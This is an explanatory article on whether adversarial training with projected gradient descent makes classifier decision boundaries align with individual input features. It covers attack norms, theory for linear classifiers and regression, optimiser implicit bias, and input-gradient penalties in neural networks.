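# Does adversarial training with projected gradient descent make neural network decision boundaries align with individual input features?

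## What it means for a decision boundary to line up with input features

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each pixel value is an input feature. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 input features. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 input features. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per input feature. The classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal.

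Neural networks trained in the usual way have decision boundaries very close to ordinary images, so a small change to the pixels can move an image across one. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% when they changed the pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the network's loss (the error score that training tries to lower).

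The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training on images with such changes already made to them. It works fairly well, and it seems to alter the boundary's shape as well as its distance from the images. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) computed a separate range for each pixel, such that the decision provably stays the same within those ranges. Some of the ranges were very wide in adversarially trained networks. They concluded that the boundary of such a network is "almost aligned in some dimensions", and that the network relies on fewer features. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "aligned" and "features" mean.

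### Adversarial training and the PGD loop

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image by the worst loss that any allowed change δ can produce:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on one image. The outer minimum adjusts the network so that even this attack does little harm. The set S holds the allowed changes, and its shape depends on how one measures size:

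- The l∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry. A limit of ε lets every pixel move up or down by ε, whatever the others do.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries.

An l2 or l1 limit applies to all the pixels together, so a big change to one leaves less room to change the rest. Under l∞, each pixel has its own limit, and an attacker may as well change every pixel at once. For an image of two pixels, the allowed changes form a square with its sides parallel to the axes under l∞, a disc under l2, and a square standing on its corner under l1. Most work on adversarial training uses l∞.

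Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a good answer:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel at the current point.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. For l∞, any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of its range.
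5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

The training algorithm then updates the network on the final image as if it were an ordinary training image. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The steps add up to more than ε on both datasets, so without the projection they could move a pixel beyond the allowed range. Under the strongest attack they tried, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with standard training.

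The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate, because the search increases the loss. In the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2024) calls "descent" incorrect and adds that practitioners prefer the version that uses the signs of the gradient. A single signed step of size ε from the original image is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which caused the fall to 6.4%.

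Step 3 matters most for the question of alignment because it moves a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 as far as a pixel with a gradient of 10. Changing thousands of pixels that each matter slightly can therefore do as much damage as changing a few that matter a lot. The attack leaves a pixel unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero.

### The boundary normal, and two senses of "aligned"

Let F be the score of the correct class minus the score of the highest-scoring other class. F is positive where the classifier is right and zero on the boundary between the two classes. At a point on the boundary, the gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary and is called the boundary normal. Each entry of this vector gives the rate at which F changes when one pixel alone changes. If a pixel's entry is zero, the boundary at that point is parallel to the pixel's axis, so a small change to the pixel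 moves the image along the boundary.

A boundary can line up with the axes in two ways. It can be parallel to some of them, which requires near-zero entries in the normal for those axes, or perpendicular to one of them, which requires one large entry and near-zero entries elsewhere. With two pixels, a boundary parallel to one axis is always perpendicular to the other, but this is not true with three. For example, a boundary with normal (2, 2, 0) is parallel to the third axis but not perpendicular to any axis.

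Liu and colleagues used the parallel sense, arguing that a pixel's range can grow without restricting the other pixels much when the boundary runs along that pixel's axis. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports alignment in the perpendicular sense. In an adversarially trained network with ten inputs, first-layer neurons whose weights point along a single input axis also have large weights in the next layer. This kind of alignment is stronger, but it describes the neurons from which the network builds its boundary rather than the boundary itself. The claim that robust networks align with pixels mostly refers to the weaker, parallel kind.

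"Near zero" needs a definition because gradient entries are rarely exactly zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients of an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found that very few entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

The angle between the boundary and each input axis is useless as a measure of alignment in high dimensions. If the normal to a CIFAR-10 classifier's boundary has 3,072 equal entries, all pixels matter equally and the boundary is as far from aligned as possible. Yet the sine of its angle to each axis is 1/√3072, or about 0.018, so the angle is about one degree and the boundary is nearly parallel to every axis. The claim that adversarial training aligns boundaries with features is therefore meaningful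 only as a comparison. Some entries of the normal have to be much smaller than others, and the difference has to be greater in robust models than in standard ones. Measures of sparsity quantify this unevenness.

### A two-pixel example

Why would adversarial training favour uneven normals at all? The reason is already visible with two pixels, given a formula for the distance to the boundary. Finding that distance exactly is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, instead treated the scores as linear near the image, which gives

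distance ≈ |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm used to measure the distance. An l∞ distance uses the l1 norm of the gradient, an l1 distance uses the l∞ norm, and an l2 distance uses the l2 norm.

Suppose F is 0.6 at some image, and compare two straight boundaries, one with normal (3, 0.1) and one with normal (2.12, 2.12).

| Distance to the boundary | Normal (3, 0.1) | Normal (2.12, 2.12) |
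|---|---|---|
| Moving pixel 1 only | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Moving pixel 2 only | 6 | 0.28 |
| l1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| l2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| l∞ | 0.194 | 0.142 |

The first boundary is nearly parallel to the axis of pixel 2. That pixel would have to move by 6 to change the decision, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The second boundary is diagonal and depends on both pixels equally.

The two boundaries are equally far from the input in l2 distance, so an l2 attacker does equally well against either. An l∞ attacker does better against the diagonal boundary. With ε = 0.15, it can lower F by 0.15 × (2.12 + 2.12) = 0.636 there, which is enough to cross, but by only 0.15 × (3 + 0.1) = 0.465 in the aligned case. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL give the general rule that an l∞ budget of ε shifts a linear score by up to ε times the l1 norm of its weights. Training against l∞ attacks therefore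 works somewhat like a penalty on that norm. The diagonal boundary is safer against an l1 attacker, so of the three norms, only l∞ gives a reason to prefer the aligned boundary.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) pictures the distance to the boundary as the radius at which a shape growing around the image first touches it. For l∞ the shape is a square, or a hypercube when there are more than two pixel values. A diagonal boundary first touches the square at a corner, whereas an axis-parallel boundary touches it along a side. The corner is √2 times as far from the center as the side with two pixel values, and √d times as far with d of them, so the square reaches a diagonal boundary at a smaller radius. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55, so an effect that looks modest in the table could be very strong on real images.

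The example assumes, however, that both boundaries classify the data equally well. If the label depends on both pixels, the first boundary will misclassify some images. A network can also become more robust without turning the boundary, either by raising F or by shrinking the whole gradient. The arithmetic therefore shows a pressure towards alignment, but experiments are needed to measure how much real networks align in response.

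### Why the coordinates matter

Whether a boundary is diagonal depends on the axes used to describe the images. If we describe the same two-pixel images by the sum and the difference of the pixels, each divided by √2, the diagonal boundary's normal becomes (3, 0) and the other boundary's normal becomes roughly (2.19, 2.05). If the attacker's square has its sides along these new axes, the l∞ distances swap, to 0.20 for the formerly diagonal boundary and 0.14 for the other. The l2 distances do not change.

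The pixel axes are special, then, because the edges of the attacker's box run along them. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) supports this point by considering a random rotation, which spreads any fixed vector almost evenly over the coordinates. After the rotation, the l∞ analysis gives the same answer as the Euclidean one up to constant factors.

Robustness in practice also depends on the coordinates. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, trained one network against l∞ attacks on pixels and another against l∞ attacks on the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The pixel-trained network kept 44.0% accuracy under the pixel attack and 27.3% under the frequency attack. The frequency-trained network kept 11.8% and 51.9%, respectively. These accuracies don't directly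 measure the boundary normals, but they fit the idea that each network adapted to the axes of its own attack.

A network may also depend on very few directions and still depend on nearly every input feature. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built a dataset with 100 input features in which a single direction separated the two classes, and rotated it at random so that this direction matched no input axis. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on it and measured how far test points lay from the boundary. The median distance was 2.5 along the informative direction, 102 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it, and 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace. The network depended almost entirely on one direction, but measuring in a random subspace made this harder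 to see. Measuring one input feature at a time would also have made it harder to see, because the informative direction was a mixture of features.

Liu and colleagues recognized the limitation in their method. They proposed using an extra orthogonal matrix to rotate the boxes away from the pixel axes, so that these "oblique" boxes could capture correlations between pixels, but left this for future work.

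### Why one normal may not describe the boundary

A normal describes the boundary's orientation at only one point. If the boundary bends, a pixel with a near-zero entry in the normal there can have a large entry a short distance away. A network could therefore have sparse normals everywhere without relying on fewer pixels overall. For example, with two pixels, the boundary could be a staircase running diagonally across the plane. Each step is parallel to one axis, so every normal has a single non-zero entry, but the decision depends on both pixels.

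A staircase-shaped boundary is plausible for these networks because many of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and this makes the boundary out of flat pieces. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the curvature of such a boundary is strictly zero or undefined everywhere, so any reported curvature is a kind of average over a neighbourhood. According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), a flat model of the boundary cannot fully explain why the same perturbation fools a network on many different images, so the bends do matter.

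Adversarial training seems to reduce the problem without removing it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature at 50 boundary points of CIFAR-10 networks. The boundaries of the adversarially trained networks were flatter, but at every point they still curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, also reports that adversarial training lowers mean curvature, and that the linear approximation is usually close when curvature near the data is low. A local normal is therefore probably a better guide to a robust model than to a standard one, so some of the difference between their normals may reflect how well the method suits each model.

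### Pixels and internal features

"Relies on fewer features" is also ambiguous because "feature" can mean an input feature, such as a pixel, or an internal feature, which is a direction or unit inside the network that represents some property of the image, such as an edge or a patch of fur. The number of input features a classifier uses is a poor guide to the number of internal features. For example, a classifier that decides by average brightness has one internal feature but depends on every pixel equally, while another might depend on only ten pixels and combine them through hundreds of hidden units.

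Elsayed and colleagues applied their distance formula to hidden layers as well as inputs by taking the gradient with respect to the hidden activations. But Liu and colleagues computed their ranges for pixels, so those ranges alone don't show how many internal features a robust network uses.

### What would count for and against the claim

The most direct support would be boundary normals that, when rescaled to the same length, concentrate on fewer pixels in robust models than in standard ones. This pattern should hold across many images and at many points on the boundary.

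Moving pixels is a useful check on the gradients, but moving them one at a time is a weak test. In the CIFAR-10 example with equal entries, a single pixel would have to move about 55 times the l2 distance to the boundary to reach it, so almost any classifier would pass. A stronger test is to move all the supposedly unimportant pixels together by a large amount and see whether the decision holds.

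If the two-pixel argument is the right explanation, the effect should also depend on the attack used in training. Concentration on few pixels should grow with ε under l∞ training and be weak or absent under l2 training. Training against l∞ attacks on frequency coefficients should produce normals that line up with frequencies. If l2 training made the normals just as uneven, robust networks might still depend on fewer pixels, but the two-pixel argument would not explain why.

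Smaller gradients alone would not support the claim. If a network's normal shrinks from (3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.01), an input with the same score gap is ten times as far from the boundary, but the boundary has not turned. Counting entries below a fixed cutoff would still show a gain in sparsity. Two findings would count directly against the claim. One is that robust models' normals are spread as evenly across pixels as those of standard models after both are rescaled to the same length. The other is that pixels with near-zero entries regain their influence as soon as other pixels change.

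A positive result means more on photographs than on MNIST. The margins of MNIST images are nearly always blank, so a network can ignore those pixels without losing accuracy. In photographs, almost any pixel may carry information, so ignoring some of them can reduce accuracy.

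## Mathematical results for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the total. A feature with a weight of zero therefore has no effect on any decision. The boundary is flat, and its normal at every point is the vector of weights, so alignment with individual features depends on how many weights adversarial training pushes to zero.

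### The worst attack on a linear score

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, and the true label y is +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. Changing the input by δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and this amount is the sum of y wᵢδᵢ over all features i.

Under an l∞ limit of ε, the most harmful choice moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction makes its term negative. Each term is then −ε|wᵢ|, and the margin falls by

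ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Under an l2 limit, the most harmful step of length ε goes straight towards the boundary, parallel to w, and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived the l∞ result for logistic regression, a linear classifier with the loss ln(1 + e^−margin). The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so a single signed step finds the worst attack and PGD could not improve on it. The paper's classifier distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under an attack with ε = 0.25. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proved more generally that, for any norm and any convex loss that meets a mild continuity condition, the worst attack shifts a linear score by ε times the dual norm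 of the weights.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no inner search. It is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁, or ε‖w‖₂, subtracted from every margin.

### Why an l∞ attack can produce weights of exactly zero

Suppose the weights are (3, 0) and training raises the second one to 0.1. The l1 norm grows from 3 to 3.1, but the l2 norm grows only from 3 to about 3.002. Increasing a positive weight raises the l1 norm at the same rate however small the weight is, while the l2 norm rises at the rate wᵢ/‖w‖₂, which falls to zero as the weight does. A tiny weight therefore barely reduces the margin under an l2 attack, so any feature that helps even slightly should get some weight. Under an l∞ attack, each unit of weight reduces the margin by ε, so a feature that adds less than ε per unit is better left out.

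The shapes of the two norms also show why an l1 limit often sets weights to zero and an l2 limit rarely does. With two weights, an l1 limit confines them to a square with its corners on the axes, and an l2 limit confines them to a disc. The best weights within either shape are where the contours of the loss, spreading outwards from its lowest point, first touch the shape. The contact is often at a corner of the square, where one weight is zero. A disc has no corners, so contact exactly on an axis would be a coincidence.

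For simple data one can solve for the weights exactly. Let the two classes be equally common, and let feature i have mean yμᵢ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Under an l∞ attack, the margin has an average of Σ(wᵢμᵢ − ε|wᵢ|) and a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, and the best weights maximise the ratio between them. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the solution:

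wᵢ ∝ sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

This operation, called soft-thresholding, subtracts ε from the size of every mean and sets any negative result to zero. For example, means of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 with ε = 0.2 give weights in the proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Under an l2 attack, the ratio becomes (w·μ)/‖w‖₂ − ε. The attack subtracts the same constant whatever the weights are, so the best proportions remain 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and l2 training doesn't change the boundary's direction in this model.

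### How this differs from an l1 penalty

The lasso, a standard method for linear regression, produces sparse weights by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training instead subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty can then fade once the classifier is confident. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin under attack. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5.

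The fading doesn't make weak features worth using again, however. For a single example, the push on weight i is

1/(1 + e^m) × (y xᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ))

The factor in front shrinks the data term and the attack term by the same proportion, so the comparison between y xᵢ and ε stays the same. With an ordinary penalty, λ stays constant while the data term shrinks, so the penalty eventually stops the weights from growing. In adversarial training, the weights can keep growing if the classifier withstands the attack on every training example. Doubling all the weights and b doubles both the margin and ε‖w‖₁, so scaling them up keeps lowering the loss without moving the boundary.

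An l1 penalty is also harder to tune in a network. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied one to the first layer of an MNIST network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large and left the training error above 5%. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on the same kind of network.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a dataset on which a linear classifier with sparse weights is more robust but less accurate than one with dense weights. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each with a mean of η times the label and noise of variance 1, for example 100 features with η = 0.3.

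A single weak feature has the right sign only about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 weak features has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier therefore does best by relying mostly on the weak features.

An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label. This changes each weak feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, so their average predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.4 in magnitude but keeps its sign.

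| Attack | Accuracy of the strong feature | Accuracy of the weak features' average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.9% |
| l∞, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 97.7% |
| l∞, ε = 0.3 | 95% | 50% |
| l∞, ε = 0.6 | 95% | 0.1% |
| l2, ε = 0.6 | 95% | 99.2% |
| l2, ε = 1.1 | 0% | 97.1% |

The ranking reverses in the l2 rows. An l2 attacker who spreads a budget of ε across 100 features can move their average by only ε/10. When the target is the strong feature alone, the attacker can apply the whole budget to it, and any ε above 1 flips its sign. The sparse classifier, which is robust to l∞ attacks, is therefore fragile under l2 attacks.

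The l∞ trade-off in this dataset applies to every kind of classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with an error rate of e on clean data has an accuracy of at most 19e under an attack with ε ≥ 2η. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under such an attack.

They also proved that adversarial training of a linear support vector machine (a classifier that penalises every margin below 1) finds the sparse solution when ε ≥ 2η, giving the weak features weights of exactly zero. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.6, a unit of weight on a weak feature changes the attacked margin by 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 on average and adds noise. Neither effect can lower the average loss, so removing the weight never raises it. The resulting boundary is perpendicular to the strong feature's axis and parallel to the other 100,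 which is alignment in both senses. Clean accuracy falls by about five percentage points.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with real pixels when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the classifier adversarially trained with ε = 0.2 gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Some of the standard classifier's weights may reflect chance correlations in a finite sample, in which case dropping them would not reduce accuracy on new images. They then trained a standard classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels. It was more robust than the adversarially trained one, so for this task at least, selecting the right pixels was enough to provide robustness without adversarial training.

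### How the weights move during training

These results describe the best possible weights. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead analyses one step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights on randomly drawn examples. The paper shifts each feature so that its averages in the two classes are aᵢ and −aᵢ, and calls aᵢ the feature's strength. Its theorem applies when the loss is convex and never increases with the margin, and when the feature is independent of the others once the label is known.

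If the feature has a positive weight, the average change to that weight in one step, for a learning rate of 1, is at most

ḡ (aᵢ − ε)

where ḡ is the average slope of the loss under attack and is never negative. (For a negative weight, the signs reverse.) With ε = 0.6, a feature of strength 0.3 shrinks by at least 0.3ḡ per step on average, and an irrelevant feature by at least 0.6ḡ. Without an attack ε is zero, and the theorem guarantees no shrinkage for a feature whose weight has the right sign. It also covers groups of features that depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels do, but then it bounds only the group's weighted average.

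The theorem gives a different result for a weight that is exactly zero. If all the weights in the group are zero, each changes by ḡaᵢ on average, without the −ε, because the attacker gains nothing by changing a feature with zero weight. A weak feature's weight therefore drifts away from zero, and the attack then pushes it back. In practice, the weight would probably hover near zero at a distance that depends on the learning rate, so counting exact zeros could miss much of the effect. Chalasani and colleagues also found that an ordinary l1 penalty made the explanations of logistic regression models almost as sparse as adversarial training did, which fits the close relation between the two methods.

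### Sparse solutions in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, and here the theory is more precise. With weights β, the worst attack adds ε‖β‖₁ to the size of each prediction error, so l∞ adversarial training minimises the average of

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)²

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, observed that l∞ adversarial training produces sparse solutions. They traced how the weights changed with the budget on a dataset of ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. The l∞ results closely resembled the lasso's, with weights reaching exactly zero one after another. The l2 results resembled those of ridge regression, which penalises the squared l2 norm and shrinks weights without eliminating them individually. The 2023 paper partly explains the resemblance to the lasso. If the outcomes are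 positive, the inputs have mean zero and the weights are small enough, every l∞ solution is also a lasso solution for some λ.

The two methods differ when there are more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and statisticians call them interpolators. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that l∞ adversarial training returns the interpolator with the smallest l1 norm if and only if the budget is at or below

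ε̄ = 1/(n‖α‖∞)

Here n is the number of examples, X is the matrix of inputs, and α is the vector that maximises α·y while keeping every entry of Xᵀα between −1 and 1. They also proved that all the weights are zero once the budget reaches ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁.

One example is enough to see why. Let x = (2, 1) and y = 1, so the quantity to minimise is the square of

|1 − 2β₁ − β₂| + ε(|β₁| + |β₂|)

A unit of β₁ reduces the error by 2 and a unit of β₂ reduces it by 1, while a unit of either adds a penalty of ε. Using β₁ is therefore always better than using β₂, and it is worthwhile as long as ε is below 2. The solution is (0.5, 0) for every ε below 2 and (0, 0) for every ε above 2. With more examples, there is usually a range in between where the weights shrink gradually. Under an l2 attack, the solution is (0.4, 0.2) for every ε below √5 (about 2.24), so it uses both features.

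The lasso reaches an interpolator only in the limit as λ goes to zero, because the squared error is nearly flat near a perfect fit and even a small penalty always moves the solution slightly. Adversarial training, by contrast, switches to an interpolator abruptly. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, its training error dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted threshold.

This result means that alignment doesn't always grow with ε. Below the threshold, even a very small ε selects the l1 solution, and the weights don't depend on ε. That solution can be very sparse. Linear programming theory shows that some interpolator of minimum l1 norm has no more non-zero weights than there are examples, so in these simulations at least 140 of the 200 weights could be zero. But an interpolator also fits noise in the outcomes, so a small ε doesn't guarantee that the features with non-zero weights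 are the relevant ones.

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, asked whether training removes the features that truly have no effect. They kept the number of features fixed, let the number of examples n grow, and shrank the budget in proportion to a power of n:

- If the budget shrinks faster than 1/√n, the attack stops mattering and the estimates behave like those of ordinary regression.
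- If it shrinks as 1/√n, the limiting distribution gives the irrelevant features weights of exactly zero with positive probability.
- If it shrinks more slowly, the attack dominates the random error, and the suitably rescaled estimates approach a fixed limit.

Attacks in l2, or in any lp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity, never gave such a probability of exact zeros.

Xie and Huo conclude that adversarial training recovers sparsity only if ε shrinks at the rate 1/√n, but this seems too strong. In linear regression with independent standard normal inputs, their formula for an ε that shrinks more slowly gives a limit of exactly zero for every irrelevant feature. Soft-thresholding suggests the same, since an ε well above the sampling error should remove any feature whose true strength is zero. This matters because experiments on images normally use an ε that doesn't shrink as the dataset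 grows.

When the perturbation budget shrinks at the 1/√n rate, the probability of keeping exactly the right set of features stays below 1 however much data there is. Xie and Huo raise this probability toward 1 by first fitting an ordinary regression and then allowing larger perturbations to the features with small estimated weights. In a simulation with ten features, three of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the error in the estimated weights was 0.050 with a 1/√n budget and 0.025 with the two-step method. A budget of 1/n, which has almost no effect on training, gave 0.030, so the sparsity from plain adversarial training came with somewhat less accurate weights.

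### How the optimiser can work against sparsity

The loss doesn't always determine the weights. If a linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack, scaling up its weights drives the loss towards zero, and usually many other weight directions would do the same. The direction that training approaches depends on the optimiser, and the optimiser's tendency towards particular directions is called its implicit bias.

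Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out the direction for a family of optimisers called steepest descent, in the limit of very small steps. Each member of the family measures the size of its steps in a different norm. Gradient descent uses the l2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, uses the l1 norm. Under an l∞ attack, the weights approach the direction that solves

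minimise ‖w‖ᵣ subject to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every training example

where r is the optimiser's norm. For gradient descent, this is equivalent to minimising ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ among classifiers that give every clean example a margin of at least 1, with a λ that grows with ε. The attack's preference for a small l1 norm therefore competes with gradient descent's preference for a small l2 norm, which favours spreading weight over many features.

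The conflict appears in a dataset with two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1. Even without an attack, coordinate descent converges to a classifier with all its weight on the first feature. Gradient descent without an attack gives the second feature half as much weight as the first. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers this ratio to 0.375, and the ratio reaches zero only at ε = 0.25. For ε up to 0.25, the limiting weights of gradient descent are proportional to (0.5 − ε, 0.25 − ε), which is the result of soft-thresholding the harder point, (0.5, 0.25), by ε.

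The way a model expresses its weights also affects which classifier gradient descent finds. Tsilivis and colleagues studied "diagonal" networks, which write each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², and train u and v instead. These networks can represent the same classifiers as a model trained on ordinary weights, but a small l2 norm for u and v means a small l1 norm for the weights, so gradient descent favours sparse solutions. The proof shows convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the minimum. In simulations where both the inputs and the true weights were dense, gradient descent on ordinary weights generalised about as well as the sparser methods in standard training, but fell behind by more than 20 percentage points in adversarial training with few examples.

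For logistic regression, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) removes the unrealistic restriction to very small steps. It proves that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the same direction, which depends on ε and generally differs from standard training's. Large steps therefore neither remove nor strengthen the attack's influence in the long run.

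However, convergence is extremely slow. The distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as ln(ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Feng and Paudice proved that this rate is exact for the two-point dataset with ε = 0.25, where the second weight should approach zero. After a million steps, the formula gives about 0.19, so the second weight would still be roughly a fifth as large as the first. A trained classifier can therefore be far from sparse even when the direction it converges to is sparse.

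### When the weights stay dense

Soft-thresholding removes a feature only if its strength is at most ε, so if every feature is stronger than that, every weight stays non-zero. The weights may still become more uneven. For two features with means of 1 and 0.3, an ε of 0.2 raises the ratio of their weights from about 3.3 to 8. If all the features are equally strong, their weights stay equal and the boundary stays as far from alignment as it can be, as with a hundred features with a mean of 0.3 at ε = 0.1. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) shows mathematically that, for two variants of a dataset with strong and weak features, the best l∞-robust linear classifier ignores every weak feature in one variant and gives positive weight to all of them in the other.

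Sparse weights can also be a poor choice when the correct classifier is dense. Tsilivis and colleagues compared theoretical bounds on the error under l∞ attacks for classifiers whose weights have a small l1 norm and for those whose weights have a small l2 norm. When most entries of each input are zero but the correct classifier depends on nearly all features, the bound is lower for the l2 group, even though l1 is the dual of the attack's norm.

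Redundant features are another source of dense weights, and they are common in images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose two features are always equal on clean data. A classifier can put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each, and the clean scores are identical. The l1 norm is 1 in both cases, so an l∞ attack does the same damage, and training against it doesn't favour dropping either feature. The l2 norm is 1 for the single weight and about 0.71 for the even split, so gradient descent's bias towards small l2 norms favours using both.

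## Mathematical results and synthetic tests for neural networks

A linear classifier gives each pixel one weight, which is the same for every image. In a neural network, a pixel's influence changes from image to image, so there is no single list of weights for adversarial training to make sparse. The nearest equivalent is the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel at a particular image. For small perturbation budgets, l∞ adversarial training acts on this gradient much as it acts on the weights of a linear classifier.

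### The attack as a penalty on the gradient

Close to an image x, the loss is approximately linear in the change δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x)

The gradient takes the place of a linear classifier's weights, so the worst l∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's l1 norm:

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived the general rule that an attack raises the loss L by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. An l2 attack, for example, raises it by ε‖∇L(x)‖₂. When ε is small, l∞ adversarial training is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with an l1 penalty on the gradient at every training image.

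One can also use the rule to choose an attack that produces a particular penalty, as Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) did in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. If the attack limits the l2 size of the change within each patch of the image, the penalty becomes the sum of the patches' l2 gradient norms. This penalty favours gradients that are zero on whole patches instead of single pixels.

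With two classes and the logistic loss, the penalty has a simple relation to the boundary normal. If F is the score gap between the right class and the wrong one, then

ε‖∇L‖₁ = ε‖∇F‖₁ / (1 + e^F)

On the boundary, F is zero and the penalty is ε/2 times the l1 norm of the normal. As with a linear classifier, the penalty shrinks as confidence grows, so it mostly affects images near the boundary.

A network can lower this penalty without any alignment by shrinking its whole gradient. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found that the average l1 norm of the gradient on ImageNet was 3,892 for a standard network and 37 for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

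### How far the approximation holds

Xie and Huo proved that the error of the linear approximation becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. Gong and colleagues bounded the error by cε²/2 for a perturbation of l2 length ε, where c is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Under an l∞ limit of ε, all d pixels can change by ε at once, so the l2 length can reach ε√d and the bound grows to cdε²/2. The bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

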